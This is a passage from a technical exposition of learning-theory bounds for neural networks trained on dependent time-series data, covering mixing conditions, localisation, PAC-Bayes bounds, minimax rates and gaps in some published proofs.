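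The theorems give a slower rate when dependence decays faster because of how they are proved. In Theorem 4.2, Kengne and Wade replace the deviation ε in the denominator of the tail bound by a multiple of M, its largest possible size. The bound then greatly overstates the probability of small deviations. Without this replacement, the same inequality gives a width of order √(log n/n) for a fixed class. The proof of Theorem 4.3 uses Diop and Kengne's inequality for power-law decay, but the series of calm spells is a counterexample to that inequality. The theorem therefore needs a different proof, although the series does not refute the theorem itself, because the series' bad event has a probability of order n^(−5), far below any fixed δ.

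Neither rate depends on the size of the network. The size appears in the minimum sample size instead. In Theorem 4.3 this condition is equivalent to

(C₅ / (2M²)) · (E₀ + ln(C₃/δ)) < n^(1−2/p)

where E₀ is the entropy formula at the coarse radius M/(2K_ℓ), C₃ is a constant of the tail bound, and C₅ depends on M and the variance constant. The entropy may therefore be at most of order n^(1−2/p). If it is, √(E/n) is at most of order n^(−1/p), which is the rate in the theorem.

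For the class with 1,000 non-zero weights and M = 1, E₀ is about 69,200 and C₅ is at least 8. The left side is therefore at least 277,000, so n must be at least 277,000^(p/(p−2)).

| p | Smallest n | Bound at that n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 million | 0.42 |
| 6 | 146 million | 0.087 |
| 4 | 77 billion | 0.0038 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^(−11) |

In every row, n times the square of the bound is 4 × 277,000, so the theorem is the √(entropy/n) law in different notation. A p close to 2 gives a nearly optimal rate only at sample sizes too large to obtain in practice. For any p, bounding the deviation by 0.1 requires about 111 million observations.

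### Letting the network grow

A fixed class leaves a fixed approximation error, so the network must grow with the sample for the excess risk to reach zero. The required growth rate depends on the best predictor. Suppose this predictor has d inputs between 0 and 1 and smoothness s, which means roughly that its derivatives up to order s are bounded.

Ohn and Kim approximate such a function on a grid, using a Taylor polynomial around each grid point, multiplied by a bump that vanishes away from the point. If the grid spacing is 1/J, the error is of order J^(−s), so an error of e requires J of order e^(−1/s). The grid then has about J^d = e^(−d/s) points. A small subnetwork of depth log(1/e) can compute each polynomial and bump accurately enough. The full network has depth of order log(1/e), width of order e^(−d/s) and about e^(−d/s)·log(1/e) non-zero weights, none larger than a power of 1/e.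 Kengne extends this result to functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs.

To obtain an excess-risk bound, Kengne sets e = n^(−1/p). For a Lipschitz loss the approximation error is then at most K_ℓ·n^(−1/p). The entropy formula contains a factor log n from the depth, another from the number of non-zero weights and a third from the logarithm itself, so E is of order n^(d/(sp))·(log n)³. Theorem 4.3 permits entropy up to order n^(1−2/p). Comparing the exponents gives

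d/(sp) < 1 − 2/p, or equivalently p > 2 + d/s

Under this condition Kengne's theorem bounds the excess risk by (2M + K_ℓ)·n^(−1/p) plus a smaller term of order √(log log n/n). As p approaches 2 + d/s, the rate approaches

n^(−s/(2s+d))

This is a slow rate. It is close to n^(−1/2) only if the best predictor is very smooth compared with the number of inputs.

For s = 2 and d = 4, the condition is p > 4, and the rate approaches n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million observations give an error of 0.03 with a grid of 1,000 points, fewer than six in each direction. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data and four times as many grid points. The demand forecaster has 24 inputs, so with s = 2 its rate is close to n^(−1/14), and halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data.

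The ignored constants are very large. For the activation max(x, 0), Ohn and Kim use an approximation theorem by Schmidt-Hieber. Its count of non-zero weights contains the factor 141·(d + s + 1)^(3+d), which is 116 million for d = 4 and s = 2. Even the coarsest approximation that the theorem covers allows about 90 billion non-zero weights, so the exponent describes behavior as n tends to infinity, not at the size of any existing sample.

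Kengne's theorem inherits the gap in the proof of Theorem 4.3. For β-mixing data, blocking can fill it. Let β(k) ≤ k^(−q) with q > 1 and use blocks of length of order n^(1/(q+1)). Neither the mixing term nor the variance bound grows with the class. The variance term in Bernstein's inequality leads to p > 2 + d/s as before. The range term, of order n^(1/(q+1))·E/n, adds the condition

p > (1 + d/s)·(1 + 1/q)

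If q is at least 1 + d/s, the added condition is no stricter and the slow rate still holds. For s = 2 and d = 4, this means q ≥ 3. With q = 2, p must exceed 4.5 instead of 4.

For the squared error, the same argument gives a somewhat better rate. The excess risk is the mean squared distance to the best predictor, so the approximation error is of order e² instead of e. Balancing e² against √(e^(−d/s)/n) gives n^(−2s/(4s+d)), or n^(−1/3) in the example. For independent observations with Gaussian noise, Ohn and Kim prove the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) up to logarithms, which is n^(−1/2) in the example. This faster rate depends on the variance condition, which a uniform deviation bound does not use.

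### From one cover to many

The union bound treats all centres as unrelated, although neighbouring centres have almost the same losses on every sample. Chaining takes advantage of this. It uses a sequence of covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and links each network to its nearest centre in each cover. The losses of two successive centres differ by at most a multiple of the current radius u, so their difference has a variance of order u². For independent data, controlling all these differences at once costs about u·√(E(u)/n), ignoring the range term. Summing over the radii gives a width of order

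(1/√n) · ∫ √E(u) du

Under exponential mixing, the long-run variance of a loss difference is of order u²·log(1/u), and the sum still converges despite the extra logarithm.

How much chaining helps depends on how fast the entropy rises as u shrinks. The class of all functions of smoothness s with d inputs and bounded derivatives has entropy of order u^(−d/s). For this class, a single cover gives a width of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), the same exponent as in Kengne's theorem, while chaining gives n^(−1/2) whenever d < 2s. With s = 3 and d = 4, chaining improves the width from order n^(−3/10) to order n^(−1/2).

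This improvement does not carry over to Kengne's networks. The entropy bound for these networks depends only logarithmically on the radius u and is already of order n^(d/(sp)), up to logarithmic factors, even when u is large. Chaining can therefore remove a logarithmic factor from the estimation error but cannot change the exponent.

For β-mixing data, the theorem of Amorino and colleagues uses a refinement called generic chaining. It divides the class into successively finer cells, which can differ in size within a step, with at most 2^(2^j) cells at step j. For each network, we add up 2^(j/2) times the diameter of its cell over all steps j. Talagrand's functional γ₂ is the largest such sum over all networks, with the cells chosen to make it as small as possible. It is at most a constant times the integral of √E(u).

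The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the difference between the losses of two candidates must have tails that shrink in proportion to the distance between the candidates. Second, if we replace one observation with another from the same distribution, the expected largest change in loss over the class must be bounded by the typical distance between the two observations.

Write m for the effective sample size, which the user chooses. For losses with Gaussian-like tails, any x ≥ 2 and any y > 0, the theorem states that

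sup_h |R(h) − R_n(h)| ≤ C·(1 + γ₂)·√(x/m) + C_Z·y

except with probability at most

5·(n/m)·e^(−x) + 8·(n/m)·β(n/m)^θ / y

C_Z measures the spread of the data, and the power θ depends on how many moments the data have. The proof splits the series into about n/m interleaved subsequences of about m observations each and couples every subsequence with independent data. The coupling limits the expected distance between an observation and its replacement, so dependence can widen the bound through y. Because chaining then controls each subsequence separately, m replaces n in the main term even when the long-run variance is small, as it does with Barrera and Gobet's interleaved subsequences.

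Amorino and colleagues consider the squared error for data with Gaussian-like tails and β(k) ≤ k^(−q). They choose m = n^((q−4)/(q+2)), which requires q > 4 because β enters through its fourth root. The estimation error is then of order γ₂·√(log m/m), plus smaller terms, with probability at least 1 − 13/m.

The effective sample size is much smaller than n when dependence decays slowly. For q = 10, a million observations give an effective sample size of 1,000, whereas blocking for bounded losses, with δ = 0.05, would leave 100,000 odd-numbered blocks of five observations each. For q = 5, the effective sample size is n^(1/7), and the stated probability is positive only from about 63 million observations. The main advantage over blocking with a plain union bound is that the data may be unbounded.

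Their application is a network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = ψ_1·σ(w_1·x) + … + ψ_K·σ(w_K·x)

with d inputs, K hidden units and weights in a bounded set. The bound on its estimation error is

C · ( √(d·log m / m) + d·log m / m + √(log d / m) )

C depends on the number of units and the limits on the weights, so the formula describes a fixed network, not one that grows. The formula also contains a factor of log m, which chaining can in principle remove. The theorem multiplies γ₂ by √x, whereas a plain union bound adds the corresponding term, ln(1/δ), to the entropy. A failure probability of order 1/m requires x to be of order log n.

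Deep networks would be harder to fit into this framework. The coupling assumption concerns the largest change in loss over the class, so the largest Lipschitz constant in the class multiplies the mixing term. For Kengne's growing classes, the available bound on that constant grows faster than any power of n, so power-law mixing cannot offset it. Berbee's lemma avoids this problem for bounded losses because it replaces whole blocks exactly, so the bound does not depend on how far an observation has moved.

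## When does a small loss variance give faster rates?

The uniform bounds give the gap between risk and empirical risk the same width for every network in a class. But a network that predicts almost as well as the best predictor h_opt also has almost the same losses, so the difference between the two average losses varies little. For a network h, write

g = ℓ(h(X), Y) − ℓ(h_opt(X), Y)

The expectation of g is the excess risk of h. The variance condition requires a constant A such that every network in the class satisfies

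E[g²] ≤ A·E[g]

The squared error satisfies it. Suppose that outputs and Y lie between −F and F, and let D = h(X) − h_opt(X) and w = Y − h_opt(X). The best predictor is the conditional mean of Y, so the noise w has mean zero given X, and its variance is at most F². Then g = D² − 2Dw, which gives E[g] = E[D²] and

E[g²] = E[D⁴] + 4·E[D²w²] ≤ 8F²·E[g]

For losses between 0 and 1, F = 1/2 and A = 2. With a million independent observations, the average loss difference is then at least 70 standard deviations above zero for a network with excess risk 0.01, and at least 7 for one with excess risk 0.0001. If the variance of g were 1 for both networks, these distances would be 10 and 0.1 standard deviations. Using the smaller deviations of networks close to the best predictor is called localisation.

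Alquier and Kengne (2024), in *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, state a more general condition, E[g²] ≤ A·(E[g])^θ with θ between 0 and 1. Under this condition, the earlier equation for the excess risk x becomes x = √(x^θ·E/n), where E is the entropy. Its solution is (E/n)^(1/(2−θ)), which gives the slow rate √(E/n) at θ = 0 and the fast rate E/n at θ = 1. Their theorems use θ = 1.

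### A bound without the square root

Kengne and Wade derive the fast bound from their generalised Bernstein inequality, with its effective sample size φ(n) and constants C, c₁ and c₂. Let G(h) be the excess risk of h, and let G_n(h) = R_n(h) − R_n(h_opt) be its empirical counterpart. The trained network ĥ has the smallest empirical risk in the class, so G_n(ĥ) ≤ G_n(h_H), where h_H is the best network in the class. Hence

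G(ĥ) ≤ (G(ĥ) − 2·G_n(ĥ)) + 2·G_n(h_H)

The last term has expectation 2·G(h_H), twice the approximation error. For the bracket, fix a network h with excess risk x. The event G(h) − 2·G_n(h) > ε is the same as

G(h) − G_n(h) > (ε + x)/2

So the worse the network, the larger the deviation it needs. If |g − E[g]| ≤ M, Bernstein's inequality and the variance condition bound the probability of this event by

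C·exp( −¼·(ε + x)²·φ(n) / (c₁·A·x + ½·c₂·M·(ε + x)) )

Since x is at most ε + x, one factor ε + x cancels, and the remaining expression is at most C·exp(−ε·φ(n)/c₃) with c₃ = 4c₁A + 2c₂M. (The printed proof has a factor 1/4 where it should have 4, which affects only constants.) The exponent now contains ε instead of ε², which removes the square root from the rate.

As in the uniform argument, a cover extends the bound to the trained network. With radius 1/φ(n), it changes the bracket by at most 3K_ℓ/φ(n), where K_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Integrating over ε then gives

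E[G(ĥ)] ≤ 2·G(h_H) + ( c₃·(E + ln C + 1) + 3K_ℓ ) / φ(n)

Because the constant c₃ is large, the fast bound improves on Hoeffding's inequality only for large samples. For independent data and a squared error between 0 and 1, c₃ is about 19, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an estimation error of about √(E/(2n)). The fast bound is then smaller only when n exceeds about 700 times the entropy. For the earlier class with 1,000 non-zero weights and an entropy of 40,500, this requires about 28 million observations.

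To get a rate, let the network grow until it approximates a target of smoothness s in d inputs to within φ(n)^(−s/(2s+d)). For the squared error, the approximation error is the square of this distance. The entropy is of order φ(n)^(d/(2s+d)) times three logarithms, so both parts of the bound are of order

φ(n)^(−2s/(2s+d))

up to a factor of about (log φ(n))³. This is the square of the slow rate φ(n)^(−s/(2s+d)).

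For s = 2, d = 4 and a million independent observations, the slow rate is 0.032 and the fast rate is 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms. The slow argument for the squared error, which already uses the smaller approximation error, gives 0.01. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the slow rate, 4 times at the fast rate, and 8 times with the slow argument for the squared error. Under exponential α-mixing, where φ(n) is 5,239, the fast rate is 0.014 and the slow rate is 0.12. The logarithms matter here, since (log n)³ is about 2,600 at a million observations, and n^(−1/2)·(log n)³ falls below 1 only from about 24 million observations.

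Localisation also works for methods other than neural networks. Hang and colleagues use a generalised Bernstein inequality to obtain fast rates for empirical risk minimisation and support vector machines on several kinds of mixing data. For support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, Hang and Steinwart obtain rates with exponents arbitrarily close to the best one for independent data, in both least-squares and quantile regression.

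### A loss difference can be negative

Kengne and Wade do not assume the variance condition. They derive it from the Lipschitz property of the loss, and this step has a gap. If the best predictor is bounded by F₀, then |g| is at most K_ℓ·(F + F₀), and therefore

E[g²] ≤ K_ℓ·(F + F₀)·E[|g|]

The printed proof has E[g] in place of E[|g|]. The two are equal only if g is never negative, but g can be negative because a worse predictor can have the smaller loss on many observations.

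Suppose the loss is the absolute loss |h(X) − Y|, and Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + t and 0 otherwise, whatever the input. The best predictor is the constant 1. For the constant predictor 0, the loss difference g is 1 when Y = 1 and −1 when Y = 0, so E[g] = 2t but E[g²] = 1. With K_ℓ = F = F₀ = 1, the claimed inequality becomes 1 ≤ 4t, which is false for every t below 1/4, and no fixed constant A works for all t.

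The resulting bound also fails, for example when the class contains only the two constants, there are a million independent observations and t = 0.0005. The expected number of ones is 500,500 with a standard deviation of 500, so zeros are in the majority with probability 0.16. In that case the trained predictor is the constant 0, which has excess risk 0.001. The expected excess risk of the trained predictor is 0.00016, which exceeds the fast bound of 0.000036 given by the constants from the proof. If t shrinks like 1/√n, the expected excess risk is of order n^(−1/2). No method can improve on this order, because n observations cannot reliably distinguish 1/2 + t from 1/2 − t.

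A lower bound on the excess risk repairs the step. Suppose that for some c₀ > 0, every network in the class satisfies

E[g] ≥ c₀·E[D²]

The Lipschitz property gives |g| ≤ K_ℓ·|D|, so E[g²] ≤ K_ℓ²·E[D²] ≤ (K_ℓ²/c₀)·E[g]. Kengne and Wade assume a bound on the excess risk in the opposite direction, E[g] ≤ K₀·E[|D|^κ], for predictors close to h_opt. This bound controls the approximation error and leads to their general rate φ(n)^(−κs/(κs+d)), but it does not limit the variance. Alquier and Kengne avoid this problem by assuming the variance condition separately from the upper bound.

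The losses in the general framework differ in how easily they meet the lower bound:

- **Logistic loss.** This loss is ln(1 + e^(−Y·h(X))) for Y = ±1. If h and h_opt stay between −F and F, its curvature is at least 1/(2 + e^F + e^(−F)), so the lower bound holds. The resulting A is 301 for F = 5. A direct calculation with probability ratios lowers it to about 11. If some inputs determine Y with certainty, h_opt is infinite there and the argument doesn't apply.
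- **Huber loss.** This loss is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear beyond. The lower bound holds if the noise falls within δ/2 of zero with probability at least p > 0 for every input, and c₀ is then proportional to p. Symmetric noise, which Kengne and Wade use to obtain κ = 2, is not enough. If the noise is always 2δ or −2δ, with equal probability, all predictions within δ of h_opt have the same risk but different losses.
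- **Absolute loss.** A noise density bounded away from zero near the median is sufficient. The example with zeros and ones has no such density.

In Kengne and Wade's application to autoregression, the noise has a continuous density that is positive everywhere, so the Huber loss satisfies the lower bound and the rate with κ = 2 still holds.

For κ = 1, the case of a general Lipschitz loss, the stated rate is φ(n)^(−s/(s+d)). If s > d, this is faster than n^(−1/2) for independent data, so the example with zeros and ones shows that the rate cannot hold for all data distributions. The example applies because constant targets are smooth to every order. If s ≤ d, the example does not contradict the rate, but the proof does not establish it either. The uniform argument still gives φ(n)^(−s/(2s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 4, this is φ(n)^(−1/4) instead of the stated φ(n)^(−1/3).

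The κ = 1 rate is correct if the variance condition is added as an assumption. The condition holds, for example, for the absolute loss with symmetric noise that is zero with probability p. The excess risk is then at least p·E[|D|], so the condition holds with A = 2F/p. Kengne and Wade (2024) state the same exponent, s/(s+d), for Lipschitz losses and strongly mixing data. The example with zeros and ones limits their result in the same way, because it uses independent data, which is a special case of strongly mixing data.

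### Separating the noise from the inputs

For the squared error, another proof avoids the signed difference g. Kurisu, Fukami and Koike (2022), in *Adaptive deep learning for nonlinear time series models*, consider the model

Y_t = m(X_t) + η(X_t)·v_t

where η is bounded, and v_t has mean zero and Gaussian-like tails given the past. The series of inputs is β-mixing at an exponential rate and need not be stationary.

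Their proof first bounds the average of (ĥ(X_t) − m(X_t))² over the observed inputs. The noise enters this bound through the sum of (ĥ(X_t) − m(X_t))·η(X_t)·v_t. If a fixed network replaces ĥ, each term has mean zero given the past, so the terms are uncorrelated no matter how strongly the inputs depend on each other. The proof therefore uses an exponential inequality for such sums instead of the one for mixing data.

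The second part of the proof uses blocking to pass from the observed inputs to fresh ones. The variable is now D², which lies between 0 and 4F², so E[D⁴] ≤ 4F²·E[D²]. Replacing E[|g|] by E[g], the mistake in the other proof, is correct here because D² is nonnegative. With μ blocks of length a, this part adds terms of order F²·E/μ and F²·β(a). The mixing coefficient β(a) is not multiplied by μ, as it would be in a high-probability bound, because Kurisu and colleagues bound an expectation.

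Blocks of length proportional to log n give, for any ρ > 1, a bound of ρ times the approximation error plus a constant times

F²·S·(L + 1)·log((L + 1)(N + 1)Bn)·log n / n

The constant grows as ρ approaches 1. If training does not reach the smallest empirical risk, the bound also contains ρ times the expected gap.

Under power-law mixing, β(k) ≤ k^(−q), blocks of length (n/E)^(1/(q+1)) balance the two added terms at (E/n)^(q/(q+1)). For q = 2, s = 2 and d = 4, the best network size gives the rate n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−1/2) under exponential mixing. Replacing n by n^(q/(q+1)), the number of blocks possible at a fixed failure probability, would give only n^(−1/3). Kurisu and colleagues get a better rate because their blocks get shorter as the entropy grows.

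In *Theoretical analysis of deep neural networks for temporally dependent observations*, Ma and Safikhani obtain a similar result for inputs that are α-mixing at an exponential rate. They assume that each noise term is independent of current and past inputs, which allows autoregression. Their bound has a factor of (log n)⁷ instead of the (log n)³ in the corresponding bound for independent data. At a million observations, (log n)⁷ is about 96 million. For s = 2 and d = 4, (log n)⁷ n^(−1/2) falls below 1 only beyond 10^24 observations, so the theorem is informative about the exponent but doesn't give a useful bound on the error at practical sample sizes.

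### Choosing the network size without knowing the smoothness

All these rates require a network of the right size, which depends on the unknown smoothness s. For example, with four inputs and a million observations, and without constants and logarithms, the best network for s = 2 uses about 1,000 non-zero weights and has an error of 0.001. For s = 1, it uses about 10,000 and has an error of 0.01. Using 10,000 weights when s = 2 raises the error to 0.01, and using 1,000 when s = 1 raises it to 0.032.

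A sparse penalty lets the data decide. Instead of fixing S, the estimator minimises the empirical risk plus

λ · Σ_j min(|θ_j|/τ, 1)

where the θ_j are the weights and biases. Each one larger than τ in absolute value costs λ, so for very small τ the penalty is essentially λ times the number of non-zero parameters. The theory requires τ to be so small that setting all parameters below it to zero changes the output by at most order 1/n.

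With this penalty J(h), Kurisu and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance to the target is at most

6 · min_h ( E[D²] + J(h) ) + C·F²·(1 + log n)/n

The minimum is over all networks within the limits on depth, width and weight size. These include the one that best balances approximation error against number of weights, so the estimator is adaptive, meaning that it reaches the corresponding rate without knowing s.

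The penalty λ on each non-zero weight has to exceed what an additional weight contributes to the random error. In the theorem, λ is larger than F²·(log n)⁴/n even for networks whose depth grows only like log n. With F = 1 and a million observations, this is 0.036 per weight, so 28 non-zero weights bring the total penalty above 1. The theorem shows how λ should shrink as n grows, but its value is too large to use at this sample size.

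### Drawing the network from a probability distribution

Alquier and Kengne avoid covers altogether. They fix a prior distribution Π over the weights before seeing the data. It favours networks with few non-zero weights, chooses their positions at random and draws each from the range −B to B. The estimator then draws one network from the Gibbs posterior, whose density relative to Π is proportional to

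exp(−λ·R_n(θ))

At λ = 0 this is the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the networks with the smallest empirical risk.

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every function f and every distribution ρ over the weights:

∫ f dρ ≤ KL(ρ, Π) + ln ∫ e^f dΠ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from Π. Because ρ may depend on the data, the inequality applies to the trained network. The last integral involves only the fixed prior, so its expectation is an average of moment generating functions of single networks. Paulin's inequality for Markov chains bounds these functions. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds.

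The divergence replaces the entropy. Concentrating ρ on a small box around good weights costs the logarithm of B divided by the size of the box for each non-zero weight. The box has to be exponentially small in the depth L, for the same reason as in the rounding argument for covers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

3·G(h_I) + const·( |I|·L·log(max(n, B, T)) + log(1/δ) + const ) / (n·γ_ps)

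for every choice I of non-zero weights, where h_I is the best network with that choice, T is the total number of weights and γ_ps is the pseudo-spectral gap. Because the bound holds for every I, it includes the best number of non-zero weights, as a sparse penalty does.

The theorem uses the variance condition to set λ = n·γ_ps/(32A + 10), which makes the variance term in Paulin's inequality only a fraction of the excess risk. Because λ depends on the pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps, the estimator needs a lower bound on it. For chains with finitely many states, the gap can be estimated from one long trajectory, but for infinite state spaces this seems impossible in general.

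One of their examples has inputs from two sources that cover different halves of the input space. The source changes with probability p at each step, which gives γ_ps = 4p(1 − p) for p up to 1/2. With p = 0.05, as in the good and bad spells, a million observations count as 190,000, and the fast rate for s = 2 and d = 4 rises from 0.001 to 0.0023. The demand forecaster's overlapping windows limit γ_ps to 1/25, so a year of data counts as at most about 350 observations.

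The theorem requires a Lipschitz loss, and the squared error is not Lipschitz if Y is unbounded. For Gaussian noise, Alquier and Kengne use the fact that all n outputs probably stay within a range that grows like √(log n). With a million observations, all the noise terms stay within six standard deviations with probability at least 0.95.

### Targets with few variables at each stage

With 24 inputs and s = 2, even the fast rate is only n^(−1/7), and halving the error takes 128 times as much data. Faster rates need more structure than smoothness. Suppose the best predictor is a composition

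h_opt = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0

in which every component of g_i depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness s_i. For example, demand might be a sum of separate effects of the last 24 values:

m(X_t) = m_1(Y_{t−1}) + … + m_24(Y_{t−24})

Each effect has one input, and the function that adds them has 24 inputs but is smooth to every order. A network can approximate the 24 effects separately on one-dimensional grids of J points and add them up, which takes 24·J grid points instead of J^24. If each effect has smoothness 2, the fast rate improves from n^(−1/7) to n^(−4/5), and halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data. At a million observations, the two rates are 0.14 and 0.000016.

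In general, the errors of one stage also pass through all later stages. A Lipschitz function enlarges them by at most a constant factor. A rougher function such as the square root can turn an error e into √e. The smoothness that counts for stage i is therefore

s_i* = s_i · min(s_{i+1}, 1) · … · min(s_q, 1)

and the stage that is hardest to estimate determines the rate:

ω(n) = max_i n^(−2s_i*/(2s_i* + t_i))

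If one-dimensional effects with smoothness 1 pass through a square root, their effective smoothness is 1/2, and the rate slows from n^(−2/3) to n^(−1/2). The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs d unless some stage uses all d inputs and has limited smoothness, so in this sense the rate depends on an intrinsic dimension. The estimator can be used without knowing which composition describes the target, since the theorem only requires that some network of moderate size approximates the target well.

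Some discontinuous targets allow even faster rates. In a threshold autoregression, the next value is a₁·Y_{t−1} if Y_{t−1} is below a threshold and a₂·Y_{t−1} otherwise. A network needs only four units to approximate the jump with a steep ramp, and it can make the ramp steeper by using larger weights without adding more. Kurisu and colleagues prove a rate of 1/n for such models, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of the same order.

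A target may also depend on the whole past. Ma and Safikhani consider bounded linear series in which Y_t is a sum of c_i·Y_{t−i} over all i ≥ 1, plus noise, and the sum of (1 + i)^a·|c_i| is finite. With n observations, they give the network only the last n^(1/(a+1)) values as input, or about 32 values when a = 3 and n is a million. They obtain the rate n^(−a/(a+1)) times (log n)⁵.

### Can another method be faster?

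A minimax lower bound limits what any estimator can achieve for the worst target in a class. For example, suppose the target has smoothness s = 2, the input has dimension d = 4, and there are n = 1,000,000 observations. We can divide the input space into 1,000 cells, each about 0.18 wide, and let the target be either zero or a bump in each cell. Smoothness 2 allows bump heights proportional to the square of the cell width, or about 0.032. Each cell receives about 1,000 observations, so if the noise has variance 1, its average over a cell has a standard deviation of 0.032, about the same as the bump height. No method can therefore reliably tell which cells contain bumps, and the mean squared error stays of order 0.032² = 0.001, which is the fast rate n^(−1/2).

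For composition targets, Schmidt-Hieber proved the lower bound ω(n) for independent data with Gaussian noise. Kurisu and colleagues prove the same bound for autoregressions, where the target also determines how the inputs depend on each other. A matching upper bound must hold for all targets at once, so they first show that the β-mixing coefficients of all series in their class fall at a common exponential rate. The rates in the table are for squared error, except for the general framework, which covers losses with κ = 2.

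| Source | Assumption on the data | Estimator | Rate for composition targets | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kengne and Wade, general framework | Bernstein inequality with φ(n); variance condition needed | Smallest empirical risk, with fixed S or sparse penalty | ω(φ(n)), more than 3 logarithms | ω(n), independent data |
| Ma and Safikhani | Exponential α-mixing inputs | Smallest empirical risk, fixed S | ω(n)·(log n)⁷ | ω(n), independent data |
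| Kurisu and colleagues | Exponential β-mixing inputs | Sparse penalty | ω(n), more than 5 logarithms | ω(n), Gaussian autoregression |
| Kengne and Wade, strongly mixing data | α(k) of order exp(−c·k^r) | Sparse penalty | ω(n^(r/(r+1))), about 3 logarithms | Autoregression with Gaussian or Laplace noise |
| Alquier and Kengne | Markov chain with γ_ps > 0 | Draw from the Gibbs posterior | ω(n·γ_ps), 3 logarithms | ω(n), independent data; also for the logistic loss |

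The upper and lower bounds for strongly mixing data agree less closely than Kengne and Wade state. Their effective sample size is of order n^(r/(r+1)), which is only √n for an autoregression with exponential mixing, where r = 1. For s = 2 and d = 4, their upper bound is therefore of order n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With Gaussian noise, the estimator of Kurisu and colleagues reaches n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors, so no valid lower bound can be as large as n^(−1/4). The exponents of the upper and lower bounds agree only as r → ∞. The later general framework closes most of this gap for exponential mixing because it uses φ(n) = n/(log n)² instead of √n.

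## Must dependence reduce the effective sample size?

Most of the rates for dependent data so far replace n with a smaller number, such as φ(n), n·γ_ps or the number of blocks. They are upper bounds, so they limit how much dependence can increase the error, but they don't show that a trained network really performs as if it had fewer observations. Whether it does depends on what the network has to estimate.

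### A loss that no method avoids

In the earlier example of good and bad spells, a state of 0 or 1 changes with probability 0.05 at every step. If Y_t is the state itself, the loss is the squared error and the class contains only constant predictors, then the best constant is the long-run mean, 1/2, and the trained predictor is the sample mean. Its expected excess risk is its variance, about 4.75/n, compared with 0.25/n for independent data.

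Replacing the sample mean with a better estimator would hardly help. Suppose the chain leaves state 0 with probability 0.05·(1 + t) and state 1 with probability 0.05·(1 − t), so that its mean is (1 + t)/2. Only the lengths of the spells in each state carry information about t. In 10,000 observations there are about 250 spells of each kind, enough to estimate t to within about 0.045 and the mean to within about 0.022, which is the same as the standard deviation of the sample mean.

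Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, prove a lower bound of this kind for linear regression with d coefficients. The inputs come from a Markov chain whose mixing time is τ, the number of steps after which its distribution is within total variation distance 1/4 of the stationary one from every starting state. If the noise may depend on the input, the worst-case excess risk of every method is at least a constant times

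τ · σ² · d / n

for large n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The proof constructs two chains that produce the same data with high probability but have different best coefficients. Up to logarithms, a method that keeps about one observation in τ and discards the rest reaches this bound.

If the noise terms are independent of the inputs and of each other, the bound drops to σ²·d/n. A parallel version of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each observation, reaches this bound up to logarithmic factors, but the ordinary version with a constant step size does not.

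Dependence can increase the worst-case error even without noise. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and an average squared component of at least 1/κ in every direction. Bresler and colleagues show that the worst-case error is then at least about (1/κ)·(1 − C/(τκ))^n for some constant C. At κ = n/τ, this bound is of order τ/n. A chain can spend a fraction 1/κ of its time in a rare region and stay there for about τ steps at each visit. Visits then begin about κτ steps apart, so a sample of length n = κτ can easily miss the region.

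These lower bounds are fairly recent. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) still listed lower bounds for nonstationary mixing series as a problem that seemed to require new techniques. Upper bounds for general losses often contain the same factor. For example, *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions* (2024) finds an effective sample size smaller by a factor of τ under exponential mixing.

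### Noise that the past does not predict

Now let the predictor use the previous state. The conditional mean of Y_t is 0.05 after state 0 and 0.95 after state 1, so the class has two parameters, and the remaining noise has variance 0.0475. We estimate each parameter from about n/2 observations, which gives an expected excess risk of about 2 × 0.0475/n. This is σ²·d/n with no inflation, although the series is the same as before.

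Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, generalise this example. In their model Y_t = f(X_t) + W_t, the class contains f, and W_t has mean zero given X_t and everything before it. Noise with this property is called a martingale difference sequence. Let D_t be the difference between a fixed predictor and f at time t. As in the proof of Kurisu and colleagues, the noise terms D_t·W_t in the loss difference D_t² − 2·D_t·W_t are uncorrelated, because their covariance at lag k is

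c(k) = E[D_0·W_0·D_k·W_k] = E[D_0·W_0·D_k·E(W_k given X_k and the past)] = 0

for every k ≥ 1. The long-run variance is therefore just c(0), with no mixing condition at all. For the demand forecaster, this requires that the 24 inputs contain everything in the past that helps to predict demand. If last week's temperature also matters, the errors can be correlated.

The terms D_t² remain correlated. They matter less, because the proof only has to show that their sample average is not far too small. Since the trained predictor has the smallest empirical risk, the sum of its D_t² is at most twice the sum of its D_t·W_t. Doubling this inequality and subtracting the sum of D_t² gives

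average of D_t² ≤ average of (4·W_t·D_t − D_t²)

The largest value of the right-hand side over the class is the martingale offset complexity. For a linear class with d coefficients and noise independent of the inputs, its expectation is at most 4σ²·d/n. The bound extends to fresh inputs if the sample average of D_t² is at least an eighth of its expectation for every predictor not already close to f. Dependence then affects the sample size at which this condition becomes likely to hold, called the burn-in, but does not change the leading term of the error.

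The argument has a further condition, called hypercontractivity:

E[D⁴] ≤ C·(E[D²])^α

At α = 2, the burn-in is about 8C·‖Γ‖² times the sum of the entropy and a logarithm. Γ is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and √(2φ(k)) at k places to the right of the diagonal, where φ(k) is the φ-mixing coefficient, and ‖Γ‖ is its largest singular value. For the good and bad spells, C = 2 and ‖Γ‖ is about 19.5, so the burn-in is roughly 100,000 observations. This is very cautious, since 10,000 observations contain about 500 changes of state.

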